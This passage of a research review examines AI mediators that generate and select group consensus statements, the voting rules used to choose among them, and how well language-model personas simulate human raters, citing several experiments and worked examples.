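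In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, participants preferred the statement revised using their critiques to the original 64% to 68% of the time. To check whether they liked it only because they had just put more work into it, the team had 50 other groups write critiques and then judge statements from two versions of the machine, only one of which was given the critiques. The groups ranked the statements that used the critiques higher.

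Tessler and colleagues measured how divided groups were by asking people, before and after the discussions, whether they agreed with a plain position such as "Taxes are too high". Each group's agreement score was the gap between the percentages for and against. A group split three to two scores 20 and a group split four to one scores 60, so one person joining the majority adds 40 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, roughly the effect of one person joining the majority in every fifth discussion. The share of unanimous groups in the first set rose from 23% to 39%.

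When 372 people read and rated one another's opinions without seeing a group statement, their agreement didn't change, which suggests that reading other people's views was not enough to produce this effect. The AI may not have been essential, since people converged by a similar amount in discussions where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's, although this finding came from an exploratory analysis.

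People with minority opinions made up 29% of their groups on average. They had 29% of the influence on the first statement and 36% after the critiques. To estimate this influence, the team converted opinions and statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, then placed each text on a line from "No, I disagree" to "Yes, I agree". An opinion's place on the line correlated reasonably well (0.64) with the position its author had reported.

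Although dissenters gained influence over the wording, opinion in the group shifted, on balance, towards the side that already had more support. The majority gained supporters in 29% to 32% of discussions that began with a disagreement, and the minority did in 20% to 26%.

Most earlier participants had come from an online recruitment platform. To test the machine on a more representative group, the team held an online citizens' assembly in 2023. The Sortition Foundation, which organises such assemblies, helped recruit 200 people who matched the UK population by age, gender, ethnicity, region and social class. They discussed nine questions over three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that citizens' assemblies usually hear. Agreement within groups rose about as much as it had among the earlier participants.

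Because every group discussed the same questions, the team could also look for shifts across the whole assembly. Support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60% to 75%, and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39% to 51%. Support for encouraging national pride rose from 42% to 57%, though the evidence for this shift was weaker. Views on Brexit didn't change.

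When many groups' opinions move in the same direction, the mediator might be influencing them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements on one side of their own middle opinion moved further towards that side, and found no clear link. This makes it unlikely that the mediator swayed groups simply by showing them more statements from one side, but it could still have swayed them more subtly, such as by giving one side better arguments in statements that sit exactly in the middle.

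### How much does choosing add?

Writing 16 statements and discarding 15 takes more computation than writing one, so it matters how much selection improves the result. Findings from the two DeepMind systems differ on this. In the 2022 system, fine-tuning added more than three times as much as selection. But Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) report in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that when the team removed parts of the Habermas Machine one at a time, the simulated election mattered most for people's approval. The later reward model was trained on data from more people, which may explain some of the difference.

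In theory, extra candidates bring smaller and smaller gains. Suppose candidates' actual approval follows a bell curve. Choosing the best of 4 with a perfect scorer would raise approval by about 1.0 standard deviations over a random candidate. Choosing the best of 16 would raise it by about 1.8, and the best of 50 by about 2.2. If the scorer's predictions correlate at only 0.5 with actual approval, each gain is half as large.

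Blair and Larson (2025), in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, propose making the choice while the statement is still being written. They represent each group member by a language model whose instructions include that person's opinion. At every step, each model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. They treat a token as one the person would favour if that person's model gives it a high probability.

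The search looks for the text with the highest value of

the lowest, over all people i, of Σ log p_i(next token, given the text so far)

This applies the rule that protects the least satisfied person to each token. But always taking the best next token can go wrong. After "Sixteen-year-olds should", if one side's models give "vote" a higher probability and the other's give "wait" a higher probability, the safest continuation may be a word that commits nobody to anything. Blair and Larson address this by looking further ahead. Beam search, their more successful method in the first experiment, keeps the four best partial statements at each step and extends them all. A sentence that begins with a disputed word can then be chosen if a later qualification makes it acceptable.

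The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is low when a model finds a text predictable. Each statement's score was its highest perplexity under any one person's model. Over three questions from the Habermas Machine data, beam search averaged 2.9. Generating four statements and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity averaged 6.4. A version of the Habermas Machine built from ordinary prompted models averaged 9.7.

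This comparison favours beam search, because it optimises nearly the same quantity that decides the winner. The results were less favourable in a second experiment, which used five other questions and a different language model. The table gives the average perplexity (lower is better) for different numbers of candidates.

| Candidates | Habermas-style method | Keep the lowest perplexity |
|---|---|---|
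| 1 | 15.5 | 18.6 |
| 5 | 17.1 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 17.4 | 9.0 |
| 20 | 19.6 | 6.9 |
| 50 | 15.6 | 7.4 |

Generating more candidates did not clearly improve the Habermas-style method. Keeping the best of 50 statements did slightly better than beam search, which scored 7.8. When another model calculated the perplexities, the gap widened to 7.6 for the best of 50 and 10.2 for beam search (lower is better). Widening the beam from four partial statements to eight made the results worse.

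The Habermas Machine may still need most of its candidates. The simple method picks the statement with the lowest perplexity, so the winner's perplexity is bound to fall as the number of candidates grows. The Habermas-style method picks by predicted rankings, so its winner may not have a low perplexity. Those predictions may also have been poor, since this version lacked the reward model that DeepMind had trained on thousands of people's ratings.

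As a partial check, Blair and Larson had GPT-4.1 rank the statements from each person's point of view and recorded the worst rank each method received from anyone. With five candidates each, the simple method (5.3) and the Habermas-style method (5.4) scored about the same. The best of 50 did much better, at 3.3, but they didn't test the Habermas-style method with 50 candidates.

No one rated these statements, so the experiments are better evidence about how to lower perplexity than about how to find agreement. Blair and Larson did compare their kind of score with ratings that 42 people had given to statements about abortion, and found a positive but "somewhat low" correlation.

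### Mediators in live conversations

In some recent trials, the model takes part in the conversation and responds as people talk. In Hale and Gratch (2026), *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, participants argued out a dispute with an AI mediator, a novice human mediator or no mediator. The AI was significantly better than the human novices at reducing negative emotion, and it also suggested more trade-offs. There was only marginal evidence that it helped people find deals that were better for both sides.

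*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) tested AI facilitators in groups of three that had to divide money among charities. Participants' average satisfaction rating was 4.5 with or without a facilitator, and their average rating for feeling heard was 4.4 with one and 4.5 without. Ratings were already high without a facilitator, which left little room for improvement, and a group can reach a better decision without its members feeling any different.

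Neither trial tests the generate-and-select design, so their results can't show why it works. The results do suggest that an AI mediator helps more when people are angry than when they already get along.

Tessler and colleagues tested groups of up to five people but expected newer models to be able to read a thousand opinions at once. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that people in larger groups would still have to read statements, write critiques and come back for later rounds. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on their behalf, with predictions replacing even the final vote.

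### One sentence, two meanings

All these systems select for approval, and a statement can win approval because people understand it differently. Suppose the voting-age group gets the statement "Young people should have a real say in the decisions that affect them." Supporters of votes at 16 take "a real say" to mean a vote, while opponents take it to mean a youth council that politicians have to consult. Everyone gives the statement 6 out of 7, so it does well under any of the rules described above. But the two sides never agreed, and they will find this out when someone proposes a law.

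Selecting for predicted agreement could make evasive or ambiguous statements more common. One of 16 candidates may score highest only because it avoids the disputed point. Training on quality ratings works against this if people give empty statements low ratings. But an ambiguous statement may not seem empty, because each reader may see only one clear meaning.

A statement can leave a question open without misleading anyone. For example, "We disagree about the voting age, but we all want better political education" makes clear that the group hasn't settled the voting age. Tessler and colleagues note that people may endorse a statement as a fair account of the discussion even when it doesn't fully match their own view.

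To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask people what a statement implies as well as whether they approve of it. In the example, they would ask both camps, "Does this statement call for giving 16-year-olds the vote?" If 85% of each camp say yes, and both still approve, they have agreed on the policy. If only 10% of each camp say yes, both know that the statement leaves the matter open. If 85% of supporters and 10% of opponents say yes, the two camps have approved different things.

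People might answer with what they want instead of what the text means. Researchers could reduce this by paying participants to guess how the other camp answered. Someone who guesses badly doesn't know that another reading exists.

A second test is to make the wording more precise. Some groups would see "a vote" in place of "a real say", and others would see "a youth council". If each version loses the support of one of the camps, the camps approved the original because it was ambiguous.

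The main experiments on both DeepMind systems measured how people rated the statements, not how they interpreted them. Several of the results provide indirect evidence about interpretation.

Bakker and colleagues sometimes withheld one or two members' opinions from the model without telling the group. Those members agreed with the resulting statements less, by about half a point on the seven-point scale, but rated their quality about the same. Pure platitudes would have pleased everyone equally, so the statements must have contained something specific to the people whose opinions the model had read. However, ambiguous wording can also be tailored to a group.

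The changes in people's positions are better evidence of common ground. Tessler and colleagues measured them with a separate plain question, so vague wording in the group statement couldn't directly produce agreement in the answers. Agreement rose, so at least some of the common ground was real. But most groups in the first set were still not unanimous afterwards. People reported no change in their view in 60% of discussions, yet in 67% they said that the final group statement expressed their current view better than their own original opinion did. Many people on opposite sides must therefore have accepted the same text. It may have described both sides well, or each side may have read its own view into it, and the ratings don't show which.

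A careful compromise and a sentence that avoids the question would both land in the middle of the line from "disagree" to "agree", so the finding that group statements nearly always fell between the members' own opinions doesn't distinguish them either.

One of Blair and Larson's examples suggests that a system that optimises perplexity can favour vague statements. It used 41 people's opinions on how to improve life in Bowling Green, Kentucky, and the surrounding county. The beam-search statement had by far the best score, at 3.3 compared with 14.1 for the Habermas-style one (lower is better). It called for better roads and traffic management, and for a community that welcomes everyone. The Habermas-style statement asked for traffic cameras, protection of tenants' rights and support for refugees, which are much easier to disagree with. General phrases are easier to predict for every simulated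 person, so the low perplexity may partly result from saying less. However, this was a single run, and the beam-search statement also named some specific problems, such as a lack of affordable housing.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) proposes that every group statement include a line naming the conflicts it hasn't resolved. Each clause would link to the contributions behind it, and participants could challenge any clause that misrepresents them. The line about conflicts would help most with ambiguity, but only if the model notices that a phrase has two readings. Participants can't challenge a misreading they don't know about. Zaghouani has not yet tested the proposal.

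How much this matters depends on how the statement is used. Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, argue that such texts should help a group think but not bind it. If the group keeps talking, someone will probably ask what "a real say" means. If a government quotes the sentence as proof of public support for its bill, half the people who approved the sentence may find they have endorsed a bill they oppose.

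Researchers could run the first test without organising new discussions, because DeepMind has published the Habermas Machine's questions and the participants' feedback. The researchers could ask new readers from both sides of each question what the winning statement calls for, and count how often the two sides give different answers.

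## Which voting rule finds common ground

A system that has generated several candidate statements needs a rule for choosing one. "Accepted by all sides" can be defined precisely in several ways, which can lead to different choices. Suppose a group of 600 people wants to lower the voting age to 16, a group of 400 wants to keep it at 18, and all 1,000 say which of three statements they approve of.

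| Statement | Approval in the group of 600 | Approval in the group of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| S1: Lower the voting age to 16 | 95% | 30% |
| S2: Let 16-year-olds vote in local elections | 70% | 65% |
| S3: Improve political education, then review the voting age | 66% | 66% |

Four simple rules turn these approval rates into a score.

| Rule | S1 | S2 | S3 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all people | 69% | 68% | 66% | S1 |
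| Midpoint of the two groups | 62.5% | 67.5% | 66% | S2 |
| Product of the two groups' rates | 0.285 | 0.455 | 0.436 | S2 |
| Minimum of the two groups' rates | 30% | 65% | 66% | S3 |

### Averages, products and minimums

The average gives each person equal weight. Replacing S1 with S2 would lose 150 supporters in the large group and gain 140 in the small one, so S1 wins by ten people. Averaging is sensible if the aim is to please as many people as possible. But 70% of the small group don't approve of S1, so it would be odd to call S1 common ground.

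The midpoint gives both groups equal weight, whatever their size. The note intercept in Community Notes works roughly this way, so Twitter replaced an average with a midpoint when it changed its rule in 2022. Bertani and colleagues report that Twitter told raters about the change in a banner on the rating screen. Because the groups have equal weight, each member of the small group in this example has one and a half times the influence of a member of the large one. If the groups had 950 and 50 members, the ratio would be 19 to 1.

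Polis multiplies the groups' approval rates, and the minimum uses only the lower rate. If 95% of the large group approve of another statement, it beats S2 under the average when just over 27.5% of the small group also approve. It needs just over 40% of the small group under the midpoint, about 48% under the product, and more than 65% under the minimum.

The midpoint is therefore still an average, so strong support in one group can offset weak support in the other. A version of S1 with approval rates of 100% and 36% would have a midpoint of 68% and beat S2, even though nearly two thirds of the small group wouldn't approve of it. Its product would be only 0.36, well below S2's.

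Under the minimum, high approval in one group can't make up for low approval in the other. Blair and Larson defend this rule by arguing that a consensus statement should be agreeable to everyone. But the rule can choose a statement that fewer people approve of overall. S3 beats S2 because four more people in the small group approve of it, although 24 fewer people in the large group do. Sampling noise may also decide the winner. If only 40 members of the small group had voted, the margin of error would be about 15 percentage points, and S3's lead in that group is one point.

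The product is a compromise between the midpoint and the minimum, and there is also a fairness argument for it. Blair and Larson use it to design a lottery over statements, choosing the probabilities that maximise the product of everybody's expected satisfaction, which economists call Nash welfare. They multiply across individuals, whereas Polis multiplies across groups. Blair and Larson's lottery is in the *ex-ante core*. This means that if 40% of the people controlled 40% of the probability and assigned it however they liked, they couldn't make any of themselves better off without making another of them worse off. In a small artificial test in the same work, neither drawing every statement with equal probability nor always picking the one with the highest total satisfaction had this property. If approval rates measure satisfaction in the voting-age example, the lottery that maximises Nash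 welfare always picks S2.

### What Community Notes adds to the midpoint

Community Notes has extra checks against one-sided support. For example, Truong and colleagues describe a cap of 0.5 on the size of a note's factor, which applies in addition to the 0.4 threshold for the intercept. How strict the cap is depends on how far apart the camps' rater factors are.

If approval counts as a rating of 1 and anything else as 0, and the penalty terms are left out, a statement's factor is the gap between the two groups' approval rates divided by the distance between their rater factors. S1 has a gap of 0.65. If the groups are at +1 and −1, its factor is 0.325, which is within the limit. If they are at +0.5 and −0.5, its factor is 0.65 and it fails. With the groups at those closer positions and a baseline of 0.2, a note with approval rates of 85% and 35% would be exactly at both limits. No note could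 pass with less than 35% in the less approving group, so the cap on the factor works like a loose version of the minimum rule.

The approval rates in the example are based on votes from both groups, but on X one side may not have looked at a note. According to the R Street Institute, the FIRM_REJECT filter can also hold back a note because only raters from one side have reviewed it.

Slanted notes are also harder to vote down. *COMMUNITYNOTES* (2025), a paper presenting a dataset of notes, describes one test under which a note becomes Currently Rated Not Helpful if its intercept falls below −0.05 − 0.8 × |factor|. The cut-off is −0.05 for a neutral note and −0.37 for one with a factor of 0.4. A note that one side hates and the other likes will therefore usually stay undecided.

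### The Schulze rule

The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of approval rates and combines them with the Schulze rule, which compares statements two at a time. If one statement beats each of the others, it wins. Sometimes no statement does, because the majorities form a cycle. For example, A might beat B with 65% of the vote, B beat C with 60%, and C beat A with 55%. The rule then compares chains of victories, measuring each chain by its narrowest win. The narrowest win in the chain from A through B to C is 60%, which is stronger than C's 55% win over A, so A ranks above C. The narrowest win in the chain from B through C to A is 55%, which is weaker than A's 65% win over B, so A also ranks above B and wins overall.

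The voting-age example has no circle if everyone ranks the statements in the order of their group's approval rates. The 600 supporters of a lower voting age then rank S1 first, S2 second and S3 third, and the 400 opponents rank them in reverse order. S1 wins because it beats each of the others 60% to 40%.

The assumption matters because approval rates don't show how individuals rank the statements. If just over 100 of the 600 supporters preferred S2 to S1, perhaps to avoid conflict, S2 would win.

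Chooi and colleagues call Schulze "inherently majoritarian" because it has two properties. A statement that beats every other statement in a two-way vote always wins. And if more than half the voters prefer every statement in some set to every statement outside it, the winner comes from that set. So if 51% of voters share a favourite, it wins, whether the other 49% find it slightly worse than the alternatives or intolerable.

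The Habermas Machine's developers found that minority opinions did influence its statements. Chooi and colleagues reply that this was an average over many discussions, and that a system presented as finding common ground should guarantee minorities some influence in every discussion. Some of the influence may also come from the generator, because if all 16 candidates are moderate, even the majority's favourite will be moderate.

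There is still a good case for Schulze. It doesn't require anyone to sort people into groups first, or to assume that "approve" means the same thing to everyone. If the group has to act on the result, a majority may also reasonably object if its preferred option loses.

Schulze is also *clone-proof*, so adding exact copies of a statement can't change whether that statement or a rival wins. Without this property, copies of a popular statement could split its supporters' votes and all lose. According to Chooi and colleagues, the Habermas Machine uses Schulze because it is clone-proof.

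### The proportional veto core

Chooi and colleagues propose replacing Schulze with a rule based on the *proportional veto core*, which Hervé Moulin introduced in 1981. For example, 40% of the voters should be able to veto nearly 40% of the statements.

More exactly, a group that makes up a share t of the voters blocks a statement if all its members prefer the same set of other statements to it, and that set makes up more than 1 − t of the pool. The core contains every statement that no group can block.

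In the voting-age example, with rankings as before:

- **S1:** The 400 opponents all prefer S2 and S3, which are 67% of the pool. A group of 40% needs more than 60%, so they block S1.
- **S3:** The 600 supporters all prefer S1 and S2, again 67% of the pool. They need only more than 40%, so they block S3.
- **S2:** The supporters prefer only S1 to it, and the opponents prefer only S3. Each is 33% of the pool, which is too little for either group. S2 remains.

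Here the core picks the same statement as the midpoint and the product, but nobody had to identify the two groups beforehand.

However, the core depends only on rankings, so it doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. Chooi and colleagues measure how far a statement is from the core by its *critical ε*, the smallest amount by which every group's threshold would have to rise so that nobody could block the statement. The critical ε is zero for S2, about 0.07 for S1 and about 0.27 for S3. By this measure S3 is much further from common ground than S1, even though two thirds of both groups approve of it. The 600 supporters rank S3 last, and the measure doesn't reflect that they like it almost as much as S2.

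When the number of statements is finite, the core always contains at least one of them, even if people agree on nothing. Halving every approval rate in the example would not change the rankings. S2 would still be in the core, though only 35% of one group and 32.5% of the other would approve of it, and S1 would still win under Schulze. A system that relies on rankings therefore needs a separate test, such as a minimum approval rate, before it presents the winner as common ground.

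Some further evidence suggests that majority rules protect minorities less well. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) compared a majority threshold with three other rules in six kinds of simulated election. In five of the six kinds, the majority threshold sometimes selected a candidate that failed the paper's test of minority protection, including in 68 elections of one kind. The other three rules never selected such a candidate.

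### Finding a statement in the core

A thousand voters can form too many groups to check one by one, but Chooi and colleagues describe a simple procedure that doesn't require checking them all. A language model writes many statements. The system then picks a voter at random, asks which remaining statement that voter likes least, and deletes it. It repeats this until one statement is left.

With enough statements, the survivor's critical ε, measured against everything the model might have written, is very likely to be below any chosen limit. The numbers of statements and questions needed don't depend on the number of voters, but halving the limit roughly quadruples both. Chooi and colleagues prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. If voters only compare statements in pairs, finding each person's least favourite takes a series of comparisons, so the number of questions rises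 steeply.

Generating a good statement takes far fewer samples than reliably identifying one. For a limit of 0.1 and 95% certainty, the paper's formulas imply that 30 statements are enough to include one that qualifies, but that picking one out takes nearly 10,800 statements and about as many questions. The larger number is a guarantee for the hardest possible case, and much smaller samples did well in the paper's experiments.

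### Tests on simulated voters

Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six American political topics. The voters were personas, invented people whose descriptions draw on US census data. In each run, GPT-5-mini wrote one statement for each of 100 personas, then ranked all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. The researchers applied the voting rules to only 20 of the voters and 20 of the statements, but calculated the winner's critical ε from the full set.

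The table gives the average critical ε on the three most polarising topics (lower is better). Veto by consumption always picks a statement from the core of the sample it is given. Borda gives a statement more points the higher each voter ranks it. Instant runoff repeatedly eliminates the statement with the fewest first-place rankings, and plurality picks the one with the most.

| Rule | Abortion | Electoral College | Healthcare |
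|---|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0000 | 0.0003 |
| Borda | 0.0075 | 0.0023 | 0.0005 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0040 | 0.0030 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0233 | 0.0063 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0460 | 0.0158 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0108 | 0.0082 |

The five voting rules ranked in the same order on all six topics, and plurality always did worse than picking a statement at random. Schulze's average critical ε values are about ten times those of veto by consumption, but still low. The difference is more serious in the worst cases, such as the worst 1% of runs on abortion, where Schulze's critical ε was about 0.14 or more, compared with 0.016 for veto by consumption.

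Unsurprisingly, the rule designed to find the core scores best on distance from the core. The experiment shows that Schulze can miss the core, but it doesn't show whether real people would regard the core's statements as better common ground. The test may also have been too easy, because the instructions told every persona to write a "bridging statement" and look for common ground. A pool of blunter statements might produce larger differences between the rules.

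Chooi and colleagues also tested the rules on real ballots, including data from the Habermas Machine, Polish local elections and Eurovision. The ranking of the rules stayed the same, so it doesn't depend entirely on simulated preferences.

They suggest Borda as a practical compromise because it is easy to calculate and explain. But Borda isn't reliably a bridging rule. In the voting-age example, if a first place earns two points and a second place earns one, Borda picks S1 with 1,200 points over S2 with 1,000.

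### When the pool is skewed

All these rules can pick a good statement only if someone has written one. Blair and Larson warn that a language model that writes the statements gains control over the agenda, whichever rule then picks the winner. The effect of this control also differs between rules. The table shows the winners if the model never writes S2, and if it writes S1 twice.

| Rule | Original pool | S2 missing | S1 written twice |
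|---|---|---|---|
| Average | S1 | S1 | S1 |
| Midpoint | S2 | S3 | S2 |
| Product | S2 | S3 | S2 |
| Minimum | S3 | S3 | S3 |
| Schulze | S1 | S1 | S1 |
| Veto core | S2 | S1 | S1 |

Without S2, the opponents prefer only one of the two remaining statements to S1. That is 50% of the pool, and they need more than 60%, so they can't block S1. The supporters can still block S3. With two statements, the veto core is the same as majority rule.

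The veto is weaker when there are fewer statements to choose from. A lone dissenter in a group of five can veto three statements out of 16 but none out of four. In the Habermas Machine, people vote on only four finalists, so using the veto core for that final vote would give a single dissenter no protection.

Writing S1 twice changes the result because the supporters now prefer half the pool to S2 and can block S2. The opponents can no longer block S1, because S2 and S3 now make up only half the pool. The extra copy would not change the result under Schulze, but Schulze's clone-proofness covers only exact copies. A model's near-copies usually differ by a phrase, and Chooi and colleagues cite an election in which almost identical candidates affected the outcome.

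They also argue that ignoring copies can be a mistake. Suppose a model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority, and a slight majority prefers the insult. Schulze treats the 99 as a single option and picks the insult. Under the veto core, any group of more than 1% of voters can block the insult if they all prefer the other 99 statements.

But suppose instead that the model writes 99 insults and one neutral statement, and 55% of voters prefer the neutral one. Schulze picks the neutral statement. Under the veto core, the other 45% can block it because they prefer the other 99% of the pool, so only insults remain. The veto core protects minorities from extreme statements only if such statements are rare in the pool.

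Chooi and colleagues accept that the pool has to be broadly acceptable to the voters. They suggest using a model fine-tuned for the purpose, or a base model that hasn't had preference training, since base models seem more politically moderate. A model could also write from the viewpoint of randomly chosen voters, as in their experiments.

Copying the voters can bring back majority rule, even though it sounds like the fairest method. If everyone in the voting-age example contributed their favourite statement, S1 would make up 60% of the pool and S3 the other 40%. The supporters could then block S3, and also S2 if somebody proposed it, leaving only S1. Chooi and colleagues prove a similar result for pools that weight each statement by its share of the voters' total satisfaction. If a majority ranks one statement first and it provides more than half of that total, no other statement is in the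 core.

Their experiments also give a reason not to rely on a model alone to find common ground. They had GPT write common-ground statements for all-conservative and all-progressive groups of personas. On abortion, when GPT was given only the topic, its statements had an average critical ε of 0.28 among conservatives and 0.02 among progressives. Giving it 20 statements from the group lowered the conservative average only to 0.23, while giving it descriptions of 20 voters lowered it to 0.11. Veto by consumption, choosing among statements written for the group's own personas, scored 0.001 or less in both groups. The gap between conservatives and progressives was much smaller on some other topics, such as healthcare.

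One remedy for a skewed pool is to let participants add to it. In *Habermolt*, each participant's AI agent can contribute a statement when it judges that an important position is missing. The agents then rank the whole pool, and the Schulze rule combines their rankings. An opponent's agent could propose S2 even if no central model had generated it. With the veto core, however, a supporter's agent could change the winner by submitting S1 again. The system would have to merge duplicates before the vote, and somebody would have to decide whether "votes at 16 in local elections" and "votes at 16 in local elections, starting next year" are the same statement.

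## Language models as stand-ins for human raters

Human ratings are slow and scarce. Miller and colleagues report that 54% of undecided notes on X have fewer than the ten ratings they effectively need to become public. Notes appear 26 hours after the post on average, while reposts on X have a half-life of about six hours, according to Bertani and colleagues. If reposting keeps halving every six hours, about 95% of a post's reposts happen before the note appears.

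A system that generates many drafts needs even more ratings. Collecting ten ratings for each of 100 drafts would take 1,000 ratings per post, nearly all for drafts the public will never see. Designers therefore use simulated raters to predict how people would respond.

### Three kinds of stand-in

Simulated raters differ mainly in what information they use about the people they stand in for. Some are trained on people's past ratings. For example, a model trained on Community Notes data can predict how a lenient, right-leaning rater will rate a new note. The Community Writer's Helpfulness Rejector is also trained on this data, but it predicts a note's final status instead of each person's rating.

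Other models work from a person's written opinion, as the Habermas Machine's reward model does. Revel and Pénigaud cite accuracy figures for two related methods. Remesh, a consultation platform, is 75% to 80% accurate at predicting votes its participants haven't cast. Models that read an interview of several hours with a person predicted that person's behavior with 85% accuracy. The tasks were different, so these figures don't show which method is better.

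The cheapest method, called *persona prompting*, is to tell a general-purpose model to respond as a particular kind of person, such as a 45-year-old white man who is a strong Republican. This needs no ratings or opinions from anyone, but the responses are then based only on what the model learned in training about such people in general.

### Supernotes

The best-tested simulated raters for bridging are trained on past ratings. In *Supernotes*, De, Baxter and colleagues (2024) used them to choose a single note that combines several unsuccessful ones. The work relied on OpenAI's small models of the time, so a system built today might do better.

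In one example, a post said that President Biden would cancel medical debt for millions of Americans if he was re-elected. Volunteers had proposed three notes, none of which had become public. One explained that the president lacked the authority, one insisted that he wouldn't do it, and one mentioned a plan to keep medical debt out of credit reports. The Supernote combined the first and third notes, with their links, and left out the argumentative second one.

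For each post, GPT-4o-mini wrote 100 candidate notes from different selections of the existing ones. The system discarded candidates that were argumentative or speculative, had broken or new links, or were too long. It then picked a jury at random from all Community Notes raters.

A neural network predicted each juror's rating from the text of the post, the text of the candidate, and the juror's rater factor and leniency. It gave a probability for each of the three possible ratings, and the system drew one at random according to those probabilities. The system then calculated each candidate's note intercept from the jury's ratings and chose the candidate with the highest intercept.

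The team trained the network on the older part of a set of 2.1 million real ratings and tested it on the most recent part. It scored an AUC of 0.85, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This means that if we pick one "helpful" rating and one other rating, the network gives the "helpful" one a higher probability of being "helpful" about 85% of the time.

The jury also had to pick the note on each post with the highest real intercept. It succeeded 70% of the time, compared with about 36% for guessing. Its success rate was 76% when there were two notes, but only 49% when there were more than three. Choosing among 100 candidates written by the same model is probably harder, because they resemble one another more than notes by different people do.

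For the human test, the team recruited 42 Americans, split equally between left and right. Each compared Supernotes with the best existing notes on 12 posts, without knowing which was which. They preferred the Supernote 75.2% of the time. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, they gave the Supernotes an average rating of 0.76 and the existing notes 0.58. The participants also rated ten polarising notes so the team could estimate their rater factors and calculate bridging scores. The average note intercept was 0.32 for the Supernotes and 0.24 for the existing notes.

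However, the 75.2% comes only from posts where no volunteer's note had become public and the simulated jury had predicted that the Supernote would win.

A second experiment measured how much the jury contributed. Twenty people compared Supernotes with randomly chosen candidates for the same posts and preferred the Supernote 61.5% of the time. The jury chose better than chance, but much of the improvement over existing notes probably came from combining those notes.

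### Why the jury's ratings are random draws

The system draws each juror's rating at random instead of taking the one the network predicts is most likely. "Helpful" is the most common rating on Community Notes, at 59.6% of the total in Truong and colleagues' data, so a system that always takes the most likely rating will predict "helpful" too often.

Suppose each juror on the left has a 95% chance of rating a candidate "helpful", each juror on the right has a 55% chance, and all other ratings are "not helpful". Taking each juror's likeliest rating gives "helpful" for everyone, which hides the disagreement between the two sides and makes support seem unanimous. Drawing each rating at random from these probabilities gives about 95% support on the left and 55% on the right. With rater factors of −1 and +1, a baseline of 0.3 and no penalty terms, the candidate's intercept is 0.70 using the likeliest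 ratings and about 0.45 using random draws.

When De and colleagues compared predicted intercepts with real ones, the average error was 0.16 using the network's most likely ratings and 0.09 using ratings drawn at random from its predicted probabilities. Random draws work because these probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that ratings with a predicted probability of 70% occur about 70% of the time. But even an error of 0.09 is slightly larger than the 0.08 by which Supernotes outscored the existing notes in the human test.

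The system could use each juror's expected rating, which is 0.95 or 0.55 in the example, instead of drawing a rating at random. If the jurors' factors and leniency are fixed, this gives the same intercept that random draws would give on average.

### How well models play partisans

Persona prompting would make simulated juries possible where no rating data exist. Researchers have mostly tested it on opinion surveys, comparing simulated people's answers with real people's.

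Language models predict people's survey answers with moderate accuracy on average. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (Ku, Liu and Hsu, 2026) tested three language models on a Taiwanese election survey. They predicted 52% of answers correctly on questions they hadn't seen, within six percentage points of a conventional statistical model trained on the same population. Accuracy was 67% on partisan attitudes but only 23% on sovereignty, which has long divided Taiwan's parties and is the kind of issue on which a bridging system needs to be accurate.

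Simulated partisans are also too extreme and too alike. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real respondents to three American surveys. The table compares the simulated answers with the real ones, and a value of 1 would be a perfect match.

| Measure | Simulated answers relative to real ones |
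|---|---|
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4 to 2.2 |
| Spread of answers within a party | 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Correlation between answers on unrelated issues | 1.6 to 4.6 |
| Share of variation explained by party | 2.5 to 7.6 |

Real people often disagree with their party about something, but the simulated people rarely did. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four measures, so a more capable model isn't necessarily better at simulating people. However, it answered only one of the surveys, and it answered all the questions for each simulated person at once, which may have made its answers more consistent.

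Simulated partisans can become caricatures when the prompt gives them a full political profile. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026), every simulated Democrat described Republicans as hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats. Removing party identification from the prompt changed the gap between the parties, but no version of the prompt matched all three benchmarks in the study. The results therefore depend on which political details the designer includes.

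One cause may be that chatbots are poor at varying their answers randomly. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that a model asked for a random number from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of calls. In seven further tests, the model gave a single answer more than 94% of the time. Yet the same model could correctly describe a 70–30 split when asked directly. Asking a model to play 100 similar Republicans may therefore produce the same answer 100 times. It may be better to ask once what share of Republicans would approve.

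Designers can make a model's answers more varied by raising the *temperature*, a setting that makes its output more random, or by telling it that real people hold mixed views. But Bang and colleagues found that these methods mostly made each simulated person inconsistent. On one survey, the methods cut the consistency of a model's repeated answers to between 33% and 59% of the human level. A simulated conservative who supports a carbon tax in one answer and opposes it in the next is a poor substitute for a conservative who has always supported it.

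Bang and colleagues got better results by giving each simulated person lasting traits, such as little interest in politics or an unusual view on one issue, and then adjusting the totals to match real polls. The errors were still larger than the differences between two samples of real people, and the method only partly helped GPT-6.1-Sol.

Simulated respondents can match poll totals without resembling real people. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured how far real respondents were from the most similar simulated person across 100 survey questions. They focused on the respondents with the poorest matches and divided their distance by the same measure for a real sample. A score of 1 means the simulated people match these respondents as closely as real people do, and higher scores are worse. Six models scored between 1.20 and 1.37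 on two American surveys. Drawing each answer at random from the real totals scored 1.16 and 1.25, better than any of the models on the same survey.

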